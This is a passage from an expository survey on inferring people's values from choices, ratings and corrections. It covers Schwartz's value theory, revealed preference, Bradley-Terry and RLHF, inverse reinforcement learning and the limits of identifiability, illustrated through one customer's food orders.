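# Learning what people value from behaviour and data when values vary with time and context

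## Values, preferences and the data that reveal them

Value inference tries to work out what matters to a person from what they choose, do, say and write, and from how they rate things. Economists use it to judge whether a policy leaves people better off, psychologists to explain attitudes and conduct, and computer scientists to build systems that act on someone's behalf. Most of their methods assume that one fixed set of values lies behind the data. This assumption fits people badly, because what matters to them differs between work and home and changes over the years. Tiredness or orders can also override their values for an evening or a month.

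### Values

A value is something a person holds to be important and uses to judge options across many situations, such as health or honesty. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has done the most to establish this definition. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) lists six features that theorists had gradually come to agree on. Values are beliefs tied to feeling, they refer to desirable goals, and they reach beyond particular actions and situations. They serve as standards for judging actions, people and events. People rank them by importance, and the relative importance of all the values an action affects guides whether people take it. This last feature causes most of the difficulty in inferring values from behaviour, because one action can affect many values. In Schwartz's example, going to church might serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence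 at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. An observer cannot tell which of these values motivated the person to go.

*Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) compares ten definitions of "value" and finds that theorists disagree about whether a value is a belief, a conception, a principle or a conviction. They agree much more that values guide behaviour by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable, which is the part of the definition needed to infer values from behaviour.

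Schwartz derived ten basic values from people's biological needs, the demands of coordinating with others, and what groups need to survive and do well.

| Value | The goal it expresses |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society |
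| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society |
| Conformity | Holding back impulses that would upset others or break social norms |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is close to |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature |

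Psychologists use this list more than any other, and computer scientists have adopted it too. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that most drew their idea of values from Schwartz, partly because the structure of his theory is easy to represent in a computer. The number ten is partly a convention. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) treats values as a continuum, like the colours on a wheel, and divides it into 19 values instead. It places staying healthy under personal security and makes protecting nature a separate value within universalism.

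A bigger drawback is that the list is far removed from what people do. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) recommend it as a starting point but consider it too abstract to link directly to behaviour. They point out that the same value can lead one person to defend a polluting factory because it brings jobs to the community and another to oppose it because pollution harms the community.

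### Preferences and choices

A preference is narrower than a value and ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, which may or may not express a value. Someone can prefer soup to salad on a cold day without any underlying value. For the philosopher C. Tyler DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a person committed to health sees it as a reason to act in some ways and not others, and still approves of caring about it after reflection, whereas a mere preference can be a whim. Values and preferences also differ in how tightly they constrain action. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate websites, contrasts a value such as universalism, which many different actions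 could satisfy, with a preference for vegan options, which points to a particular button.

Choice is the act of taking one option from a set. Behaviour is everything a person does, including habits that involve no comparison of options.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. If a person takes x when y was also on offer, the choice reveals a preference for x over y. The consistency condition, known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a person who has revealed a preference for x over y must never reveal one for y over x. Someone who orders salad from a menu that includes fries should not order fries from another menu that includes salad. If a person's choices from every possible menu pass this test, an observer can construct a ranking that accounts for all of them. The method is attractive because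 it needs no access to anyone's mind and the data can prove it wrong.

Sensible people break the axiom, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a guest who stays at a friend's house for tea rather than go home. On the next visit, the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the guest leaves in a hurry, having learned something about the evening from the offer of cocaine.

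A more serious problem is that choices that pass the test can also mislead. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe a decision maker who receives the files of two job candidates and takes the one on top, so an observer concludes that he thinks better of that candidate. They also imagine a person who follows a bad rule of thumb and always picks what makes him least happy. His choices are perfectly consistent, but an observer would infer the exact reverse of his true ranking. People also have preferences they never get to act on, such as a preference for winning one lottery prize over another.

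Economists still disagree about what a preference is. Many treat it as shorthand for a pattern of choices, while others hold that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. The first view is of little use for learning values, because choices can misrepresent what people value. The issue has returned in AI research. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls work "preferentist" if it assumes that preferences adequately represent values, and objects that preferences fail to capture the content of the values behind them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods for training language models on human preferences treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging.

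### One customer's food orders

Suppose a food-ordering app has two years of records on a customer called Ruth. She orders salads at weekday lunches and fried food late at night. She orders less meat than she did two years ago. During one month of night shifts she ordered far more takeaways than usual.

Ruth's orders don't reveal a consistent preference, since she has often chosen salad over fries and often chosen fries over salad. An economist could restore consistency by treating fries at noon and fries at midnight as different goods, but then we couldn't use her choices at noon to infer what she prefers at midnight. It is more useful to ask why her orders vary, and there are at least four reasons.

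Ruth's lunches seem to vary with context. Her values may be the same at noon and at night, with health mattering more before an afternoon's work and pleasure mattering more after it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) allows for this by treating values as enduring and using the term "value priorities" only for what a particular judgement activates. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found that participants from several cultures, on average, gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions of law and rights (0.201 against 0.153), but much less on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361).

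Ruth's late-night fries look like temptation, because that afternoon she would have said she meant to eat well, and the next morning she regrets the order. DesRoches describes a similar case, in which Joe, who is committed to his health, is about to enter a cafeteria and knows that the cake will tempt him away from the fruit. Critics whom DesRoches cites reply that Joe may also care about small pleasures and spontaneity, so the cake need not be a mistake. They have a point, since Schwartz's list includes hedonism and we can't tell from an order history whether an order was a lapse or a treat.

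The decline in meat could be a value change, meaning a lasting change in what Ruth values, perhaps because she has come to care about animals. It could also be a change of belief. A bad blood test could have convinced her that meat was bad for her, even though she values her health no more than before. Similarly, a person who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may drop fluoride toothpaste while caring about her teeth as much as ever. Higher prices could also produce the same decline.

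Ruth's month of takeaways looks like compromise under pressure, since she would rather have cooked but was working nights. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of an employee who values honesty but is told by her manager to withhold information from a client during a negotiation. She may comply without valuing honesty any less. Tzeng and Dignum expect people's behaviour to realign with their values over longer periods.

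Temptation and pressure both lead to short-term compromise, in which a person temporarily acts against longer-term values without giving them up. Temptation changes what Ruth wants at that moment, while the night shifts change what she can manage and how hard it is for her. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, gather evidence for most of these influences from psychology and economics: hunger changes how patient people are, scarcity makes them favour immediate relief, and their priorities shift as they age.

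The distinctions affect what the app recommends. If it treats the night-shift month as a change of values, it will keep recommending takeaways after the shifts end. It will also keep recommending burgers to someone who has lost interest in them if it treats the drop in meat as a passing phase.

### Four pieces of notation

Researchers who want a computer to do the inferring have to write all this down more exactly. They begin with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action and serves as a formal stand-in for what the person values:

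R(situation, action), for example R(weekday lunch, salad) = 2 and R(weekday lunch, fries) = 1

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. If Ruth orders salad at eight weekday lunches out of ten, then

π(salad | weekday lunch) = 0.8

The app can estimate a policy by counting orders. It has no way to count rewards, so it needs a behavioural model, the assumption that links values to behaviour, errors and biases included. A common one is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often but not always:

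π(a | s) = exp(β · R(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · R(s, b))

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and the sum runs over every available option b. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With the two rewards above and nothing else on the menu, Ruth orders salad 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. A strong liking for salad with careless choosing can therefore produce the same record as a mild liking with careful choosing.

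*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes a person's underlying commitments from the process that turns them into answers, and notes that imitating someone's responses is a different goal from learning what they believe. An app could predict Ruth's next order accurately while being wrong about her values.

Time needs a formula of its own, because people usually care less about a benefit the later it comes. Samuelson's exponential discounting, from 1937, shrinks the value of a good A by the same proportion for each unit of delay:

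v(A, t) = v(A, t₀) / (1 + r)^(t − t₀)

The discount rate is r, t₀ is now and t is when the good arrives. At a rate of 10% a day, a meal worth 10 now is worth about 9.1 if it comes tomorrow and 8.3 if it comes the day after. Each day of delay reduces the value by the same proportion, so the ranking of two future options never changes as they draw nearer.

People's rankings do swap as rewards get closer. Many people would take one apple today over two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days over one in 50. If two apples are worth twice as much as one, the first preference requires a discount rate above 100% a day and the second a rate below it, so no single rate fits both. After 50 days, someone with these preferences will reverse her ranking without having learned anything new, which economists call time inconsistency.

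### What each kind of data records

Ruth's order history is only one kind of evidence. Elicitation, which is any procedure that draws out evidence of what a person values, can produce several other kinds.

| Data | What it records | Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | What the person did and when | Two years of orders |
| Pairwise choices | Which of two options the person took | She taps one of two suggested dishes |
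| Ratings | A score for one option, on a scale that people use differently | Four stars for a curry |
| Corrections | A change the person makes to something already proposed | She removes the bacon from a suggested order |
| Text | Reasons, plans and feelings in the person's own words | A review mentions that she is cutting down on meat |
| Questionnaires | How important the person says general principles are | She rates protecting the environment as a guiding principle |

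Several of these fit the noisy-rationality formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and language as choices from a set, with the chosen item in the numerator and the whole set in the denominator. For a comparison, the set has two members. For a correction, it contains every change the person could have made, and for language, everything they could have said. Researchers can then pool different kinds of evidence about one reward function, but someone has to specify the sets. This is hard because it is often unclear which options a person considered. If Ruth didn't choose the lentil soup, she may have rejected it, or she may never have scrolled down to it.

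The sources often disagree, which makes pooling them harder. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, participants' profiles from an abstract questionnaire only weakly matched the priorities they expressed in concrete situations. McKinlay and colleagues describe an experiment in which estimating people's value rankings from both their stated motives and their choices worked only slightly better than using stated motives alone. The reviewers suspect that the values driving a choice may differ from the values people cite to justify it.

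Ruth's records don't show which options she noticed, how reliably she picks the better one, or whether she wants the same thing when she orders at midnight as she does at noon, so an observer has to make assumptions about these to infer her values. What must an observer assume to infer values from such data, and how much do the inferred values change when the assumptions change?

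## Inferring values from choices and actions

Most methods for inferring values from behaviour rely on the noisy-rationality formula. They start from the behaviour and use the formula to find the rewards that would make it most likely. One family of methods uses single choices between two options, and the other uses sequences of actions, in which what a person does now affects what she can do later.

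### Choices between two options

Suppose Ruth's app repeatedly shows her two dishes, A and B, and records which one she taps. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each option a utility u, a number for how much the person wants it:

P(A over B) = exp(uA) / (exp(uA) + exp(uB))

This is the noisy-rationality formula for a menu of two, with β absorbed into the utilities. Only the gap between the utilities matters, since adding 5 to both leaves the probability unchanged. Rearranging the formula gives the gap:

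uA − uB = ln(P / (1 − P))

If Ruth taps A 73 times in 100, the estimated gap is ln(0.73 / 0.27) = 0.99. A hundred choices give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 1.44. If she taps A all 100 times, the formula gives no finite answer, because it estimates the strength of a preference from how often the person goes against it.

With more than two dishes, a computer searches for the utilities that make the full set of recorded choices most probable. These utilities also predict choices between dishes that Ruth has never seen side by side. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, then A's is 2 higher than C's, and she should pick A over C 88% of the time. Real choices can also form a cycle, which no set of utilities can reproduce. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that people sometimes prefer A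 to B, B to C and C to A, because different attributes decide different comparisons. Ruth might take soup over curry because it is healthier, curry over pizza because it is cheaper, and pizza over soup because it tastes better.

### Training language models on comparisons

Developers use the Bradley-Terry model to train language models, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate good example replies. They then show people two replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the answers. The reward model gives each reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the gap between two scores sets the probability that a person prefers one reply to the other. Training minimises

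−ln P(preferred reply over rejected reply)

averaged over all the comparisons. If the preferred reply leads by 1, this penalty is 0.31, and if it trails by 1, the penalty is 1.31. Training therefore pushes the scores towards the order that people chose.

In the third stage, developers adjust the language model so that its replies score well, while penalising it for moving too far from the model that came out of the first stage:

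maximise the average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(new model ‖ first-stage model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' reply probabilities differ, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. Training includes this penalty because the reward model only estimates what people want. If training optimizes the reward model's score too far, the score keeps rising while the quality of the replies, as people would judge it, starts to fall.

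The best policy under this objective multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r / λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the first-stage model gives two replies equally often, and 73 raters in 100 prefer the first, so that its score is higher by 1. The trained model then gives the first reply 73% of the time at λ = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at λ = 0.1. The result at λ = 0.1 is good if the other 27 raters made mistakes, but if they hold different values, the model almost never gives the reply they prefer. Raheja and Pochhi cite research that calls this effect preference collapse and finds that it most affects groups with few members in the data. They also cite a proof that pairwise choices alone can't reveal what kinds of rater are in the pool, which requires rankings of three or more replies.

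A popular shortcut called direct preference optimisation skips the reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy so that the reward becomes λ · ln(new probability / original probability) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the method compares two replies, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons. The shortcut still uses the Bradley-Terry model, so it keeps that model's assumptions about how people choose.

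### Sequences of actions

The Bradley-Terry model treats each choice in isolation, ignoring what it makes possible later. Suppose Ruth goes to the supermarket on Sunday evenings and cooks on Mondays. An observer who saw only her Sunday trips would infer that she prefers supermarkets to takeaways, though she may dislike shopping and do it so that she can cook on Monday.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes such consequences into account. The observer supplies a list of possible situations, or states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. The observer also supplies a discount factor γ, which multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay, as in Samuelson's exponential discounting. From these inputs and the observed behaviour, IRL produces a reward function.

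For Ruth, the method needs rewards under which shopping and then cooking is at least as good as two nights of takeaways. With γ = 0.9, this means

R(shop) + 0.9 · R(cook) ≥ 1.9 · R(takeaway)

If takeaways are worth 0, a reward of −1 for shopping and 2 for cooking satisfies the condition. So does a reward of 1 for shopping and 0 for cooking, which would mean that she enjoys the shopping itself.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out their condition, which must hold for every action a that the person does not take:

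(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state. P₁ is a table of the probabilities of moving between states under the person's own actions, Pₐ is the same table for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R gives the total discounted reward from each state onwards if she keeps acting as she does now. Multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ compares the total she can expect after her own action with the total she could expect after action a. The condition therefore requires that she can never do better by switching to another action.

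A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added two rules for choosing among the candidate rewards. The first favours rewards that put the person's action well ahead of the next-best one. The second penalises large rewards, which leaves most states with a reward of zero. Standard linear programming then finds the best candidate quickly. Both rules seem reasonable, but they reflect the researchers' preference for clear and simple explanations rather than evidence about the person.

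When there are too many states to list, the reward becomes a weighted sum of features, such as the price of a meal or the time it takes. If the observer has only a sample of the person's behaviour, the algorithm starts with trial weights and finds the best policy for them. It then adjusts the weights so that the person's behaviour scores higher than the policies found so far, and repeats the process.

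This approach assumes that the person is maximising something, which economists can test first. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) uses Afriat's theorem, which extends Samuelson's consistency condition to chains of purchases. If a shopper bought basket 1 when she could have afforded basket 2, and basket 2 when she could have afforded basket 3, then she must not buy basket 3 at prices that make basket 1 strictly cheaper. If her purchases pass this test for every such chain, some utility function explains them all, and the method returns a set of utility functions that fit. Krishnamurthy considers a single best estimate useless here, since any rescaling that ranks the baskets in the same order fits the data equally well.

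Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm can perform nearly as well as an expert, measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may not recover that function. The algorithm is therefore adequate for imitating a driver but not for finding out what the driver cares about.

### Maximum entropy

People also make mistakes, and a method that assumes perfect choices has trouble with them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the perfect chooser with a noisy one. They add up the features along each path a person could take, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and multiply each total by a weight. The probability of a path is then

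P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Σ exp(θ · f(other path))

Here f(path) is the list of feature totals, θ is the list of weights, and the sum runs over every possible path. This is the same noisy rationality model, with whole journeys as the options. Many probability distributions would reproduce the average features of the journeys in the data. This one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preference between paths beyond what the averages require.

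The algorithm finds θ by repeating three steps. It works backwards from the destination to get the probability of each turn under the current weights, then works forwards from the start to get how often a driver would use each road. It then moves each weight by an amount proportional to

(average feature total in the data) − (average feature total the model predicts)

If real trips include six miles of motorway on average and the model predicts four, the weight on motorway miles goes up. The process stops when the two averages match.

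Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the rest from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the real route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model. The learned weights therefore captured something drivers care about besides speed. The method also converts the weights into seconds, which shows how much time a driver would give up to avoid a hard left turn.

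The preferences inferred from behaviour depend on which options the model assumes people choose between. If three routes are equally good, and the first junction separates route 3 from a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third of the traffic. A model that applies noisy rationality separately at each junction gives route 3 half of the traffic and the other two a quarter each. If a driver takes route 3 half of the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, the junction model implies that she is indifferent between the routes, whereas the maximum-entropy model implies that she prefers route 3 by ln 2, or about 0.69.

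A later version, maximum causal entropy, works better when chance affects what happens next. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular form of IRL at the time.

### Bayesian inference

The methods so far return one set of rewards, even when the data fit many. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return a probability for every possible reward function. They start from a prior, which records how plausible each reward function is before any behaviour comes in, and update it with Bayes' theorem:

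P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) · exp(β · Σ Q(s, a, R))

The sum runs over the observed actions. Q(s, a, R) is the total reward that a person with reward function R can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. As before, β sets how reliably she picks the better action.

Suppose Ruth chose salad for eight of ten weekday lunches and fries for the other two, and that lunch has no effect on later meals. Suppose also that there are only two hypotheses, equally likely beforehand, that she prefers salad by 1 or that she prefers fries by 1. Each salad multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by exp(β), and each portion of fries divides them by the same amount, so the final odds are exp(6β). The probability that she prefers salad is then 99.8% at β = 1 and 77% at β = 0.2. The lunches are the same in both cases, so the extra confidence at β = 1 comes entirely from assuming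 that she chooses more carefully.

Calculating the probabilities of thousands of possible reward functions directly is impractical, so Ramachandran and Amir use a random walk. At each step, the algorithm makes a small change to the current rewards, calculates the ratio of the new version's probability to the old one's, and accepts or rejects the change at random according to that ratio. Over many steps, it visits reward functions roughly in proportion to their probability. The average of the visited rewards is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error.

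The prior makes explicit some assumptions that are hidden in other methods. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm gives the most probable answer under one particular prior, in which most rewards are close to zero, if the person's policy is optimal and fully known. In simulations with between 10 and 1,000 states, the Bayesian method estimated the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. But the simulated agents had fixed rewards, so the tests could not show how well the method works for someone whose values vary.

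### Separate measures for named values

A reward function alone doesn't show which values it reflects. If Ruth's reward for salad is 2, the reason could be health, thrift or concern for animals. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first learns what each named value means in a particular setting, and then how much weight each agent gives it.

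In their example, a driver cares about efficiency and sustainability and gives efficiency twice the weight. Less negative scores are better.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total (2 × efficiency + sustainability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

She takes the highway, although it is the worse route for the value she weights more heavily. An observer who guessed her top value from this trip would get it wrong. The weights also depend on the units, since measuring fuel on a different scale would change them but not what she does.

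The first step needs comparisons of how well two courses of action serve one value, including how large the difference is. Observing only the best behaviour would not be enough, because if an agent who cares only about safety always takes action a, we cannot tell from her behaviour whether b is safer than c. A neural network learns a reward function for each value from the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula to express the size of each difference. The second step uses a version of maximum-entropy IRL to find the weights on the values that reproduce the agent's behaviour.

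Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on two simulations. In the first, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism, which means following good practice, against proximity, which means saving lives whatever the danger. The learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones. In the second, drivers on a map of 714 Shanghai road segments balance sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned weights reproduced the drivers' routes, apart from ties between equally good ones, but were sometimes well off:

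| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Comparisons of random routes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |

The method gives sustainability a weight of 0.148 for the driver in the second row, who does not care about it at all. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares about only one often appears to care about both. The observer would need roads where the two values conflict, because more trips on the same roads would not help.

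The tests were easier than real life. The agents were simulated and chose by the formula that the method assumes, and the method had access to their full policies instead of a sample of trips. All agents also shared one understanding of each value, which people from different cultures may not do. Each agent's weights were the same everywhere. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want to let the weights vary with context, and give the example of a driver who usually favours efficiency but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas.

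### Corrections

Demonstrations and comparisons take extra effort, while people make corrections whenever a system gets something wrong. Most methods that learn from corrections use the change the person makes. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also used the timing of the correction. The data were 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robotic arm as it picked up and put down objects.

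Wang turned each correction into two kinds of comparison. "How" comparisons assume only that the person's corrected movement was better than what the robot was about to do, not that it was ideal, at each of 30 matched points along the two paths. "When" comparisons assume that the person saw the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse until she intervened, so each moment was better than the one after it. A neural network then learned to score the robot's behaviour to match these comparisons. The formula is close to Bradley-Terry, but uses the normal curve to turn a difference in scores into a probability.

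Nobody can observe a person's true opinion of a robot's movements, so Wang checked the scores on two related tasks: working out where the person wanted the object to go, and predicting how soon she would step in. In the runs Wang used to choose settings, "how" comparisons did better on the first task, with an error of 0.07 against 0.16, where 0 is perfect. "When" comparisons did better on the second, missing the moment of intervention by an average of 0.94 seconds, against 1.18. A combination of the two did well on both tasks, though it did not significantly beat the better single source on either. It also worked about as well on people whose corrections were not in the training data.

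The timing of a correction therefore gives information that its content does not. In Ruth's case, an app could record how many suggestions she puts up with before she edits one, as well as what she removes. But the study shows only that people agree about how a robot arm should move towards a known goal. They may agree much less about honesty or health. The assumption of steady decline would also fail for someone who steps in late because she was distracted.

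### Where the algorithms assume fixed values

Pooling data from different times can hide changes in what people prefer. Ziebart and colleagues combined trips by 25 drivers at all times of day to learn what they call a collective utility function. Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that the IRL algorithms of their time looked for a single reward function to explain all the observations. Suppose Ruth picks salad over fries 80 times in 100 at noon and 20 times in 100 at midnight. If we fit a Bradley-Terry model to each time separately, the gap between salad and fries is 1.39 at noon and −1.39 at midnight. If we pool the data, she picks salad 100 times in 200 and the gap is 0. The model then describes her as indifferent, although she has a clear preference at both times, and more data would only make this wrong answer look more certain.

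The second is the single list of weights, θ in the maximum-entropy formula. A researcher can add the time of day as a feature so that one list covers both noon and midnight, but she has to know in advance which features of the context matter. The weights also stay fixed across all the observations. Ruth's meat orders decline over two years, but the fitted weights show a moderate liking for meat throughout. Ramachandran and Amir state this assumption explicitly: the person's policy does not change with time or with what has happened to her before. Some newer methods let the rewards change over time.

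The third is the treatment of errors as independent noise. The formulas multiply the probabilities of separate choices, which assumes that one error doesn't make another more likely. Suppose that Ruth normally orders a takeaway one evening in five, but orders ten in a row during a run of night shifts. If the choices were independent, the chance of this would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, so the algorithm can fit the ten orders only by raising the reward for takeaways. But the night shifts caused all ten, so together they reveal little more about her values than one of them would.

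## Why behaviour alone does not determine values

More data would sharpen most of the estimates described so far, but values are only partially identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would leave several answers possible. Sometimes this happens because different reward functions lead to the same behaviour under one behavioural model. Watching the person in other circumstances can often show which reward function is right. A harder problem is that the observer doesn't know the behavioural model either, and more watching does not solve that.

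### Different rewards, same behaviour

In the earlier example, when Ruth's fridge is empty, she can shop, which fills it, or order a takeaway, which leaves it empty. When it is full, she can cook, which empties it, or order a takeaway, which leaves it full. Shopping is worth −1 to her, cooking 2 and any takeaway 0, with γ = 0.9.

In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues described a way to change rewards without changing the best course of action, known as potential shaping:

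r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and Φ, the potential, can be any number for each state. With Φ = 0 for an empty fridge and Φ = 2 for a full one, Ruth's rewards become:

| Fridge | Action | Original reward | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Shop | −1 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Empty | Takeaway | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full | Cook | 2 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
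| Full | Takeaway | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 | −0.2 |

Ruth behaves identically under the original and new rewards, even though shopping is a chore under the original ones and a pleasure under the new ones. If she weighs total discounted rewards with β = 1, in both cases she shops 60% of the time when the fridge is empty and cooks 64% of the time when it is full. The changes cancel out because the extra 1.8 she gets for filling the fridge on Sunday equals the 2 she loses by emptying it on Monday, discounted by a day.

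Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain the ambiguity by counting. Ruth has four rewards, two in each state, but her behaviour supplies only two independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves two numbers free, one for each state. They prove that, for a noisily rational person, an observer can pick any figures for how good it is to be in each state, and exactly one reward function will fit both those figures and the behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, traces economists' version of the result to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar.

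The ambiguity grows if rewards can also depend on how an action turns out, as Skalse and Abate (2024) allow in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose four in five of Ruth's deliveries arrive on time. A reward of 2 for a punctual delivery and −3 for a late one averages 1, and so does a reward of 1 for every delivery. Her orders therefore can't show how much she minds late deliveries.

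Both sets of rewards give the same prediction for what Ruth will do next week, but their predictions differ if her circumstances change. Suppose a new flatmate eats everything Ruth buys, so the fridge is always empty by Monday. Under the original rewards, she now shops only 27% of the time, because the trip no longer leads to cooking. An observer who had settled on the other rewards would predict 69%. Recalculating the shaping term for the new situation would correct the error, but an observer who has only the figure 0.8 can't tell which part of it is shaping.

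*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives a cruder example. The observer sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. These rewards fit the behaviour perfectly, but they treat every action as a goal in itself. Ruth would seem to like shopping more than ordering takeaways merely because she shops more often.

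### What other circumstances can settle

The flatmate also helps the observer work out Ruth's rewards. Shopping and takeaways now both leave the fridge empty, so Ruth's choice between them depends only on their immediate rewards. If she shops 27% of the time, shopping is worth ln(0.27 / 0.73), or about −1, relative to a takeaway, which rules out 0.8. Her behaviour before and after the flatmate's arrival together determines all four rewards, up to a constant added to all of them. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that two sets of behaviour identify a reward function up to a constant if the consequences of actions, or the discount factors, differ enough between them.

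If the two situations are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the rewards. In some situations, the person also never has to choose between things they care about, as on the Shanghai roads, where saving time usually saved fuel too. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that in such an environment even unlimited, ideal feedback leaves the reward ambiguous. An observer also learns nothing about the rewards in situations that the person never reaches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this gap in its formal account of what behaviour leaves undetermined.

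The proof by Cao and colleagues also requires the same reward function in both situations, which is a strong assumption to make about a person. Living with a flatmate might not change Ruth's priorities, but a month of night shifts or a move to another city could. The observer would then be treating two different reward functions as one.

Economists who can't observe a second situation often assume that they know the reward for one action in every state. If takeaways are worth 0 to Ruth whether the fridge is full or empty, only the original rewards fit. Rawat and Rust warn that when this assumption is wrong, the model can still fit perfectly while the rewards are wrong. Suppose Ruth feels slightly guilty about ordering in while food goes off in the fridge, so a takeaway is really worth −0.2 to her when the fridge is full. An observer who assumes 0 will conclude that shopping is worth −1 to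 her when it is really worth 0.8. An error of 0.2 in the assumption has produced an error of 1.8 in the estimate, and the observer wrongly believes that she dislikes shopping.

All these results rely on exponential discounting. If people discount hyperbolically, rewards that fit their behaviour can even imply different best courses of action, as Skalse and Abate (2025) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

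### Any reward fits any behaviour

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how Ruth's rewards turn into actions. A good fit can't confirm this assumption, because the noisy rationality model fits almost anyone's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if a person takes every available action at least occasionally, some reward function will explain her behaviour under this model, even if she doesn't choose that way. The reward function the observer infers may therefore not be hers.

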